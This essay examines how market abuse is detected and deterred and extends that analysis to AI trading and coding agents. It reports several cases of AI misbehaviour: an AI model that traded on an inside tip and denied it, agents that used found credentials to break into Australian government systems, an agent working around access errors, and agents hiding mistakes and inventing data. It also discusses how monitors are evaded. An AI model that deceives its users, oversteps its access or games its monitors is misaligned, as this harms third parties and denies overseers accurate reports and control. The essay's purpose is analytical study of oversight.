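FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 1,781 market abuse referrals in 2020 and 1,369 in 2024, a fall of about 23%, while the number of events processed each day more than doubled, from 315.4 billion to 716 billion. Referrals may not have risen with volume because FINRA has limited staff to investigate alerts. It is also possible that most of the new events were harmless orders and cancellations from automated traders, in which case there was no extra abuse to refer. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

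Many referrals do not lead to a case. FINRA made roughly 450 insider trading referrals in 2023, about nine times the number of insider trading cases the SEC prosecutes in a typical year, although several referrals can concern the same case and some go to other authorities.

Figures from the UK show more of the steps in between. As in the EU, brokers and trading venues must send the authorities a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) when they suspect market abuse. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) counts these reports in *Number of STORs received 2025* and describes how it handles them in a reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). Its *Enforcement data* covers its formal investigations, which it calls operations.

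| Stage | Number | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious reports received | 3,806 | 2025 |
| of which insider dealing | 3,124 | 2025 |
| of which market manipulation | 679 | 2025 |
| Preliminary reviews in progress | 71 | 30 September 2025 |
| New operations in the "Markets" category | 3 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| All "Markets" operations in progress | 22 | 31 March 2026 |

Staff assess every report, aiming to finish within 30 days. They then either close it or open a preliminary review to gather more information, and they may also pass it to a regulator abroad. In 2024, a report took 80 days on average from receipt to the end of any review.

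Three new operations in a year is few, but it does not mean that the FCA ignored more than 99% of violations. A report records a suspicion, several reports may describe the same trader, and one operation can cover many people and firms. The FCA can also restrict a firm's activities without opening an operation. That year, it secured prison sentences totalling 11 years in two insider dealing cases, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA cracks down on illegal promotions and market abuse*.

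The EU publishes no comparable figures linking reports of suspicious trading to penalties. The number of these reports fell slightly in the latest count, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA report on STORs* (2025). EU authorities imposed more than 970 administrative sanctions in 2024, according to *Focus on Sanctions* by the FMA, Austria's financial regulator. But those sanctions cover many kinds of financial rules, so the total doesn't show how many reports of market abuse led to a penalty.

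Whether a case survives depends partly on how easily the authorities can win it. Perino collected data on 465 people whom US authorities had accused of insider trading. Nearly half of the civil cases settled within 30 days of filing, and the median defendant in these cases made less than $50,000 in direct profit. More than 93% of cases concerned mergers, financial results or trials of medical products, where it is easy to show that the information mattered. The SEC lost more than 16% of its cases against people who got their information at third hand or further from the source, compared with 6.5% of the others. An agency with few trial lawyers has good reason to prefer simple cases, even when the violations in complicated ones do more damage.

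### Proving intent

At the end of a quarter, an index fund may buy a stock just before the close because it must match the official closing price. A fund manager who wants to improve the quarter's results may send the same orders. Only the manager is manipulating the market, but the order records don't show the difference. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš report that proof of intent often requires a recorded phone call or an intercepted email in which the manipulator explains the plan.

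Trading software can make intent easier to prove if a person specified what it should do. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing, used programs he had commissioned. The programmer testified at his trial that Coscia had wanted large orders to act as decoys and avoid being filled. Prosecutors could therefore show the jury that the programs were designed to deceive.

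An agent that learned to spoof by trial and error would leave no such evidence. Its developer would have told it to make a profit, and no person would have specified decoy orders. If the developer had seen the agent spoof in tests and released it anyway, investigators could use the test results to show that the developer knew of the risk. But releasing it despite the risk may only be reckless, and under the CFTC's guidance, recklessness is not enough for spoofing, though other laws might still apply.

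The problem grows when several algorithms learn in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders who repeatedly receive private information about an asset and decide how much to trade. Each trader is a separate Q-learning algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of its estimated payoff for each quantity in each situation. At first it often picks quantities at random, and later it almost always picks the one with the highest estimate. Its inputs are the previous price and the asset's previous and current value. It can't communicate with the other algorithms, and nobody programs it to cooperate.

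The algorithms nevertheless learn to trade less on their information than they would in a competitive market, so prices reflect less of that information and all the algorithms earn more. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens.

When there is little random trading and prices are informative, the algorithms learn something like a threat. They trade gently as long as prices respond moderately to news. If prices respond strongly, which suggests that someone traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while and profits fall. Economists had already shown that rational traders could sustain collusion this way, but these algorithms do so without any understanding of their opponents.

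Where prices are too noisy for that, a flaw in the learning process has a similar effect. An aggressive purchase turns out badly if other investors happen to buy at the same time and drive up the price. After a few bad results, the algorithm stops making aggressive trades, so it never learns that they would have been profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

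Competition law offers little help, because enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent and would find neither. Price alerts would not help much either, because the algorithms profit by keeping price movements small.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires a secret agreement. That is a fair point about the word, and a court may well agree. But the algorithms in the simulations still earned more than competitive traders would, at other investors' expense. If no law forbids this behaviour, surveillance that caught every violation would still miss it. It is still unknown whether commercial systems behave this way. The simulations used simple algorithms in a stylised market, while real trading firms face more competitors and keep changing their software.

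Insider trading raises a different question about intent, because liability depends on what the trader knew. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the language model GPT-4 acted as a stock trader. The researchers told it that trading on inside information was prohibited, then gave it a tip about a coming merger. It bought the stock, and when they asked about the trade, it denied having used the tip. If a broker's AI agent did this on a real exchange, a court would have to decide whose knowledge and whose decision counted.

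It is unclear how US law applies to insider trading by AI. Manabat, in *Artificial Insider*, finds no statute or SEC rule on it and argues that it is debatable whether firms' existing legal duties cover the risk. The courts derived the US ban from duties of trust between people, such as an executive's duty to shareholders, and it is hard to say what duty software owes to anyone.

*Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025) examines when EU law could attribute an AI system's knowledge and conduct to the people or firm that use it. EU law already protects a firm if effective internal barriers kept the inside information away from the person who made the trade. The paper considers whether courts could extend this protection to users of AI who had built in comparable safeguards, creating a "compliance by design" defence. A court would then examine how the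 firm designed the system, which is much easier to establish than what the system "knew". However, a firm with good safeguards might escape liability even when its agent traded on inside information.

### Years between the trade and the charge

Coscia began spoofing in August 2011. Civil regulators in the United States and Britain announced settlements with him in July 2013, and a US grand jury indicted him in October 2014, just over three years after he started.

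Navinder Sarao, who traded US stock index futures from London, went on for longer. US prosecutors charged him in February 2015 over spoofing that had begun in 2009. He was active on May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Few trading days have received more scrutiny, but the official SEC and CFTC report published in September 2010 did not identify him.

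Both men used automated programs and left complete electronic records. Insider trading cases can take as long. The SEC brought its charge five years after the Incyte trade. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš searched legal records up to the start of 2009, but the last prosecuted manipulation in their sample took place in 2005.

These intervals are longer than the detection delay, because investigators may find a violation early and then spend years building the case. Coscia's settlements came 15 months before his indictment. The FCA closed 36 operations of all kinds in the year to March 2026. Fifteen had been open for more than five years, and 16 ended with no further action. Some of that time went on court proceedings and recovering criminal profits. The FCA attributes long investigations to complex evidence, uncooperative suspects, contested findings and delays in the courts. It is trying to move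 faster, and between July 2024 and March 2026, ten operations reached a public outcome within 16 months.

### What money and software could change

Better software could find some of the violations that raise no alert today. It could link trading in a takeover target to trading in its rivals and in the ETFs that hold its shares. It could also account for motive. Traders manipulate closing prices more often on the last day of a month or quarter, especially in stocks that mutual funds own heavily, so a small price rise on such a day deserves more suspicion than the same rise a week earlier. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš suggest using their model to refine alerts in this way.

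Software can also speed up routine work. The FCA (2026) reports that AI automation cut the time its supervisors need for simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes. A similar time saving on suspicious reports would free investigators for harder cases, but it wouldn't shorten trials.

Larger budgets also help, though perhaps less than one might hope. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that a 1% increase in a regulator's budget per stock raises the rate at which it prosecutes manipulation by 1.5%. At that rate, doubling the budget would nearly triple the share of manipulated closing prices that authorities prosecute, from about 0.3% to a little under 1%. A doubling is within the range of the study, where regulators' budgets more than doubled between their lowest and highest points. The effect could be larger for insider trading before mergers, which authorities already catch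 at a much higher rate.

Regulators cannot recover a trader's motive with more money or better software if the trader left no record of it. If an honest fund and a manipulator send identical orders, a better classifier will still flag both or neither. Traders can also adapt to any alert if they can guess how it works, like the manipulator who settled for a 2% price move.

If a learning algorithm has no intent to prove, lawmakers would have to change the offence, for instance by prohibiting certain patterns of orders regardless of their purpose. Regulators could then act on trading records alone, but they would also punish some honest traders whose orders happened to fit the pattern.

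## Deterrence: how penalties work on traders, firms and AI systems

Surveillance that misses most violations can still be worth having if it deters people from committing them. The catch rate doesn't measure this deterrence, because it counts only violations that took place. If fear of prosecution stopped nine in ten would-be inside traders, and authorities caught one in seven of the rest, the catch rate would be about 14%, yet surveillance would have prevented most of the harm. This is the best argument for weak surveillance, and an AI developer could make it too. Whether it holds depends on how strongly potential rule-breakers respond to the risk of a penalty, and on who counts as the rule-breaker when software breaks the rule.

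### When a violation pays

The standard model comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be by spending their time and money on something else. If *Y* is the gain from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction, *f* the penalty in money terms and *U* the value that the offender puts on an outcome, the expected value of the offence is:

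*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to *Y* − *p* × *f*, so the violation is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty.

Suppose an insider can make $100,000 by trading before a merger and has a 14% chance of being prosecuted. If the authorities take back the profit and add a fine of three times that amount, the penalty is $400,000. The expected penalty is then $56,000, which is less than the gain, so the trade is worth making. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed about $714,000, or roughly seven times the gain. But if the true chance of prosecution is 25%, which is also consistent with the merger data, the expected penalty from the same $400,000 is $100,000 and the insider breaks even on average.

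Prison changes the result. *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?* gives the maximum US penalties for an individual as 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. If our insider would pay $1 million to avoid prison and the end of a career, the total penalty is $1.4 million, and even a 14% chance of it means an expected loss of $196,000. But insiders act on their own estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of prosecution at 5% expects to lose only $70,000 and makes the trade. Patel and Putniņš mention overconfidence and mistaken beliefs about detection as possible reasons why people break the law anyway.

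At the 0.3% catch rate for manipulated closing prices, a penalty would need to be more than 300 times the gain to deter manipulation. The manipulation can also cost very little. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe an example in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*. On the last trading day of February 1999, managers at RT Capital pushed up the price of one stock. Buying at the inflated price cost the firm about $1,200 and added $3.2 million to the reported value of its holdings, on which it charged a percentage fee.

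### Why not just raise the penalty?

Becker asks how much enforcement a society should pay for. He divides the total loss from crime into three parts: the damage from offences minus what offenders gain, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Fines cost society little because somebody else receives the money, but prisons are expensive. A government that minimises the total loss will usually tolerate some crime rather than pay to catch every offender.

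The model also appears to justify weak surveillance. If a regulator halves the probability of conviction and doubles the penalty, the expected penalty stays the same and the regulator saves money on investigators. Taken to its limit, the argument leads to a tiny chance of a ruinous penalty.

Becker gives reasons to stop well short of that. Juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems excessive. He also cites studies of seven serious crimes across US states, which found that crime usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means that offenders on balance like risk, so a small chance of a large fine deters them less than a large chance of a proportionately smaller one. Cutting surveillance and raising penalties to match would then increase crime. Courts also cannot collect a fine larger than the offender's wealth.

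### What happened when enforcement grew

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that a 1% increase in a regulator's real budget per stock is associated with 2.0% less manipulation of closing prices. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling the budget would cut manipulation by about three-quarters. Authorities would still prosecute less than 1% of the remaining manipulation, so nearly all of the benefit would come from deterrence.

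That is a surprisingly large response to such a small risk. At a catch rate of 1%, manipulation is still profitable unless the penalty is at least 100 times the gain. Perhaps manipulators greatly overestimate the risk, fear for their careers, or respond to informal warnings that don't appear among prosecutions. The estimate may also be too high. It relies mainly on changes in budgets over time, and budgets in the United States and Canada rose steadily through the decade, so it could include the effects of anything else that reduced manipulation in those years. The estimate could also be biased downward, since governments may spend more when manipulation is common, which would hide some of the deterrence. And it is based on prosecutions in only eight legal cases.

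In 2010, the SEC began a programme that pays people for reporting violations and protects them from retaliation. By 2016, it had produced more than 14,000 tips, about 1,000 of them on insider trading. Patel and Putniņš estimate that the share of mergers with insider trading fell from 26.63% in 2010 to 21.12% in 2016, and that the share of earnings announcements with it fell from more than 10% to less than 5%. They also estimate that the programme roughly tripled the chance of detecting insider trading on earnings announcements.

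Both changes are in the direction that Becker's model predicts. But the programme covered the whole US market at once, so we can only compare before and after, with no unaffected group. Prosecutors in Manhattan were also pursuing prominent hedge fund managers around that time, which may have scared other traders just as much. Patel and Putniņš collected cases filed by the end of 2017, and insider trading cases can take five years to file, so many prosecutions for trades in 2015 and 2016 would be missing. A model's estimates could easily show this gap as a decline in insider trading. Even taken at face value, the 2016 figure for mergers is slightly above the average since 1996.

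Other research supports the general idea. Patel and Putniņš cite a finding by Marcin Kacperczyk and Emiliano Pagnotta that insiders trade less aggressively when the legal risk is higher. A study of 103 countries by Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that laws on financial conduct improved markets only where authorities enforced them. Enforcement probably deters some market abuse, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

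### Manipulators in a laboratory

An experiment avoids many of these difficulties because the researchers know who is manipulating and what each share is worth. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš recruited 96 students to trade in small electronic markets, each with 12 traders and 16 periods of 200 seconds. The share was worth 20, 40 or 80 units of experimental money, and each trader learned one of the two wrong values. No trader knew the true value, but together they could work it out by watching each other's orders.

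In one version, the researchers secretly chose a manipulator in half of the periods. The manipulator received 250 units, plus 15 for every unit by which the last price exceeded the period's median price, and faced no penalty. Manipulators tended to sell shares in the middle of the period to raise cash, then buy heavily in the last ten seconds. They sent about 12 times as many highly aggressive buy orders as ordinary traders. By the end of the period, they had increased the average pricing error by about 10 units, or between 13% and 52% of the share's value.

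Another version added a penalty. In each period, one trader could either manipulate or sit out and collect 250 units for certain. If at least eight of the other 11 traders guessed that manipulation had occurred, the manipulator lost as much as he or she would otherwise have gained from it. In Becker's terms, the penalty was twice the gain, so manipulation was profitable on average if the chance of detection was below one half.

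Students who manipulated received 296 units on average, counting those who lost money, yet students turned down about seven of the 32 opportunities (22%). Those who did manipulate became more cautious. At the peak of their buying, they made less than a quarter as many purchases, and the peak came ten seconds earlier, before the final moments when a jump in price would look most suspicious. The closing price was no longer significantly less accurate than in a market without manipulators.

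This result favours deterrence, because only 65% of the other traders' guesses were right when manipulation took place. It also confirms that manipulators who trade gently to avoid notice do less damage.

Even with the penalty, the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed almost as wide as without it. Honest traders still worried that someone might be manipulating the market, so they bore a cost even in periods when nobody was.

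The 22% is not a reliable estimate for real markets. The penalty version involved only 24 students, who earned between $15 and $45 for the session and knew exactly how detection worked. A quarter of those who chose to manipulate expected enough of the others to notice. Real manipulators of closing prices appear far less likely to be caught, though they also have much more to lose.

### Who is deterred when an AI system breaks the rules

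If a trading agent spoofs, nobody can fine it or send it to prison. The developer or the broker pays any fine. Becker's condition therefore applies to the firm's decision whether to release the agent with its flaw, rather than to the decision to spoof.

Suppose that redesigning the agent would cost the developer $2 million in work and lost sales, and that releasing it unchanged would cause $10 million of harm to other traders. The redesign is worthwhile for society. But if the developer has only a 14% chance of having to pay for the harm, its expected cost from releasing the agent unchanged is $1.4 million, which is cheaper than the redesign. With a 25% chance, the expected cost is $2.5 million, and the redesign is cheaper. Damage to the firm's reputation, or personal penalties for the executives who approved the release, could also persuade the firm to redesign. A firm can respond to these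 risks because it has money, plans ahead and employs people who fear for their jobs.

The model responds to penalties only if someone builds them into its training. With reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract points from the reward whenever a training program detects spoofing. The arithmetic is much like Becker's. If the program detects one spoof in seven, it must subtract more than seven times the profit to make spoofing unattractive. A developer can usually detect a larger share by inspecting every order in a simulation. However, training against a monitor can teach a system to avoid being flagged rather than to stop spoofing. After training ends, a fine on the firm doesn't change the model unless someone retrains it.

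Language models can also read that someone is watching and act differently as a result. Apollo Research's experiment with GPT-4 is an early example of a model weighing the risk of discovery. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes the demonstration, which Apollo presented at the UK's AI summit in November 2023. The model managed investments for a fictional company in financial trouble. A user gave it a tip about a merger and warned that management would not be happy to discover a trade based on it. The model at first declined to trade because the risk was too high, but it then traded on the tip and denied doing so.

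The user then reminded the model that the merger announcement was only hours away, and added that a downturn could finish the company and that everyone was counting on it. The model wrote that the risk of doing nothing seemed to outweigh the risk of insider trading, and it bought the stock. It then told its manager that it had based the decision on market information and internal discussion.

The model's written reasoning looks a lot like Becker's calculation of gain against risk. Increased pressure was enough to move the model from refusal to purchase, even though nothing the user said in between made detection less likely. It was also odd for the model to weigh this risk, since it had no career or savings to lose. It probably learned to reason this way from text written by people who did. However, a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of what produced its decision.

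One demonstration can't show how strongly a risk of detection deters a model. To measure this, a researcher would keep the tip and the pressure the same, vary the stated chance of an audit, and count the illegal trades over many runs. The result would apply only to the model tested, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Even if the effect were strong, a model that behaves well only when it expects an audit may behave badly wherever it concludes that nobody is checking. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

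Deterrence may also work less smoothly on copies of one model than on a population of traders. Traders differ in wealth, nerve and beliefs, so a slightly higher risk of prosecution deters a few more of them. Thousands of copies of the same model, given similar instructions, may nearly all respond in the same way. A warning that works could therefore deter nearly all of them, but if a common situation makes it fail, it could fail for most of the copies at once.

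### Paying for harm or preventing it

Since penalties work mainly on the firm, a government must decide how far to rely on them. It can make developers pay for harm after it happens or impose safety rules in advance. *Regulation versus Litigation* describes regulation as mainly preventive and litigation as mainly deterrent. Regulators also tend to write specific rules with the help of experts, while judges and juries apply general standards.

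In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman described the choice as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For the trading agent, the inputs include its permissions, its order limits and the tests it passed before release. The output is the harm its trades do to other people. An inspector can check an order limit in an afternoon. Measuring the output requires finding the spoofed trades and working out what the price would have been without them, which market surveillance often fails to do. But inputs can be a poor guide to harm, since an agent might pass every required test and still spoof, or fail one and never hurt anyone.

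Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that should determine the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Developers generally know more than regulators about the risks of their AI systems, which favours liability over regulation. The developer has the test results, understands the product and knows what a redesign would cost. A regulator that lacks this information may demand an expensive safeguard against a trivial risk or overlook a serious one. Liability gives a developer that knows about a flaw a reason to act on it, at least if it expects to pay for the harm. The regulator can have better information when the harm arises from many firms' products together. If several brokers' agents learn to trade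 in ways that distort the same prices, a regulator with records from the whole market could see the problem before any one developer does.

Firms' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer rules to liability. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose no more than $5 million, whether its agent causes $10 million of harm or $500 million. With a 14% chance of having to pay, its expected cost is at most $700,000 in either case, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger loss than the smaller one. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* likewise treats firms' inability to pay as a reason for regulation. Large AI developers have far more money, so liability works better against them for ordinary losses, but some harms that people fear from AI would exceed the assets of any company. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, note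 that governments often regulate large firms with ample resources, so inability to pay can't be the only reason for regulation.

Whether anyone would sue depends heavily on the type of harm. A customer whose account an agent has emptied will notice and know whom to blame. Spoofing may cost thousands of traders a few dollars each, and most will never learn that the price was false, let alone whose software was responsible. Even specialised market authorities miss most such violations. A developer could also make itself harder to sue by keeping poor logs, which is a good reason to require logs in advance.

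Liability is often cheaper to administer than regulation. Courts need to act only when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to check every product, including the harmless ones, and AI developers update their products often. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that lawsuits are therefore the better tool for very unlikely events. That makes sense for the many AI products whose worst failures are small. It is much less convincing for an unlikely event that would bankrupt the developer, because liability would save administrative costs but provide very little deterrence.

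Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct constraints. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator could require a cap on the trading agent's open orders, which is easy to verify before release, and leave the developer liable for any spoofing that stays under the cap. The developer would still have a reason to fix a flaw that its own tests revealed but the regulator had never heard of.

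## What monitoring of deployed AI systems catches

A developer can repair a flaw, or pay for the harm it caused, only if somebody notices what the system did. People can't read everything that thousands of AI agents do, so other AI models can screen the records first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its own system of this kind in March 2026. Six months later, it had to explain to the Australian government why it had taken weeks to notice that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website.

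### How a runtime monitor works

OpenAI monitors the agents that write and edit code for its own staff, as Tarre (2026) describes in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. After an agent finishes a session, software sends the complete record to GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's language models. The record includes the agent's instructions, replies, and written reasoning, along with its commands to outside tools and the results. GPT-5.4 checks the record for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. It assigns suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who investigate. Staff see only these flagged sessions, which gives other users some privacy.

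A monitor can also score each action, for example by its estimated probability of misconduct, and raise an alert when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless actions.

A monitor for the trading agent would read the customer's request, the agent's plan and its orders. If the plan included large buy orders that the agent meant to cancel, the monitor could identify spoofing even if the order records alone were ambiguous.

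OpenAI's monitor can only report misconduct, because it reviews a session after it has ended. The review happens within 30 minutes, and serious cases then go to a person. If an agent works for three hours and does something harmful in the first five minutes, almost three and a half hours can pass before anyone learns of it. OpenAI says that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they take effect, which would allow it to block harmful ones. The ability to halt an agent is of little use if the alert arrives after the agent has finished. Guidance from Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), calls for monitoring throughout a task and suggests live monitoring, alerts, logs and a way to halt the agent.

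### Five months of watching coding agents

By March 2026, OpenAI had run the monitor for five months on tens of millions of sessions. Its *coverage* of coding traffic, meaning the share it reads, was above 99.9%. Most of the traffic it missed came from custom or local setups.

No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them because staff had tried to provoke the agents. Typically, an agent tried too hard to finish its task. One agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before it switched to a permitted method. Others tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the first agent's behavior and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

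Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million and all 1,000 moderate alerts were mistaken, the false alarm rate at that level would be only 0.005%, or one session in 20,000. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000 would have produced about 130 false alarms a day.

We cannot infer a monitor's recall from its coverage or false alarm rate. A monitor that read every session and never flagged one would have perfect coverage and no false alarms, but it would miss every unsafe session.

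OpenAI's best evidence on recall from real use is that the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, along with some that nobody had reported. A monitor that failed this test would clearly be inadequate, but a poor monitor could also pass it, because employees mostly report problems they can see. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions. The misconduct is obvious in 20 of them, and the monitor flags all 20. In the other 80, the misconduct is buried in a long series of commands, and the monitor flags only 10. If employees report eight of the obvious sessions, the monitor will have flagged every session they reported, even though its recall is only 30%.

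The number of reports matters too. If employees report only ten sessions, a monitor that catches three-quarters of such cases still has a 6% chance of catching all ten. With 30 reports, even a monitor that catches 90% has only a 4% chance of catching them all. Catching every case in a long run of reports is therefore good evidence that a monitor detects the kind of misconduct employees notice, but very little evidence that it detects other kinds.

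Planted violations avoid this problem because the testers know where every violation is. OpenAI says its latest monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. It also says the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects, and the result applies only to the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many violations the monitor misses in real traffic.

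A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. If the two models were trained similarly, the monitor might miss misconduct that it would commit itself. OpenAI runs several monitors over the same sessions, including some older models. That should help, unless the older models miss the same misconduct.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding them.

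Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in the United States), it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It used this access to search source code and system information for the figures it was seeking. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

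OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened. In July, its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI then searched billions of its earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations its models had affected, and found the Medicare breach.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
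| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the website is vulnerable | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

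OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was investigating another one. The agent's run had left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct it months later, but that evidence hadn't led to an alert that anyone acted on.

An OpenAI spokesperson explained the three-month wait by saying that the company had not known about the breach, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*. That accounts for at most 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI told anyone in Australia, because its security team had documented the incident 29 days before the company sent notice. OpenAI emailed the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the manner of the notice unacceptable and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in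 *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. The government set up a taskforce to investigate the incident and consider whether anyone committed a crime.

The first notice was also wrong about credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. On September 28, the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Working out what an agent did can evidently take a while, even for the company that ran it.

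This was an internal run, so it is imperfect evidence about released products. A developer may watch an experiment less closely than a product with customers, and public products have more safeguards. In other ways, OpenAI was better placed to monitor this run than a product, because it had set the task itself, knew that the model was supposed to use published information, and had no customer's privacy to protect.

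The coverage figure from March offered no reassurance about this agent, because it described coding agents in standard internal use. This agent was researching a question about public spending during training and evaluation. A developer that reviews almost all traffic of one kind can therefore still miss misconduct in another.

### Other cases that came to light late

The same review found that OpenAI's models had accessed three other Australian agencies' systems in June. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used credentials from a public crime map to retrieve system settings and logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to download survey totals from the health department's reporting system. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past the access controls, and the data they downloaded seems to have been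 public. OpenAI found this activity in mid-August. It told the Victorian health department on September 10, the crime statistics bureau on September 18 and the institute on September 24 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The last notice came after the prime minister had mentioned the other agencies in public.

Some of these cases are hard to classify. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian information the agents should have been able to see, because that depends on the agency's policies. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the session contained a violation. Market surveillance has the same problem with orders that might be manipulative, but its reviewers have a legal definition to work from.

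OpenAI also learned of the Hugging Face breach only afterwards. In its incident report, which Forlini summarises, OpenAI blamed poor monitoring of its agents and poor alarms. The company says it has since improved both.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, which outsiders discovered. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their report on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to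 cases it had already described of misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. This suggests that OpenAI knew about the agents' posts and decided not to report them separately. If so, we can learn little from the case about how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, and outsiders can't judge a monitor by the incidents its owner chooses to announce.

OpenAI began to publish cases more systematically on September 16, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, these included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission, all during training or evaluation. OpenAI also said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling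 at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened.

These delays are short compared with those in market enforcement, where a case can take years. But they cover only violations that were eventually found, which makes detection look faster than it is. A violation from June that is still undiscovered doesn't lengthen the average.

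*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen come from the compilers' own tests of models' capabilities, 21 from reports that Anthropic publishes with its Claude models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. In 25 incidents, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

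None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. The compilers conclude that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if developers applied it. It is encouraging that these agents left evidence, and investigators in the Medicare case could likewise still find the breach in old records. But an agent that had erased its traces would probably not appear in the catalogue, and the compilers say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report. The eight legal cases behind the estimates of closing-price manipulation have the same weakness, because they include only people who got caught.

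### What experts say is missing

For a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and gathered the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies at three workshops in April and May 2025. Everyone seemed to agree that deployed AI systems need monitoring, but the field had few best practices or validated methods and no common vocabulary.

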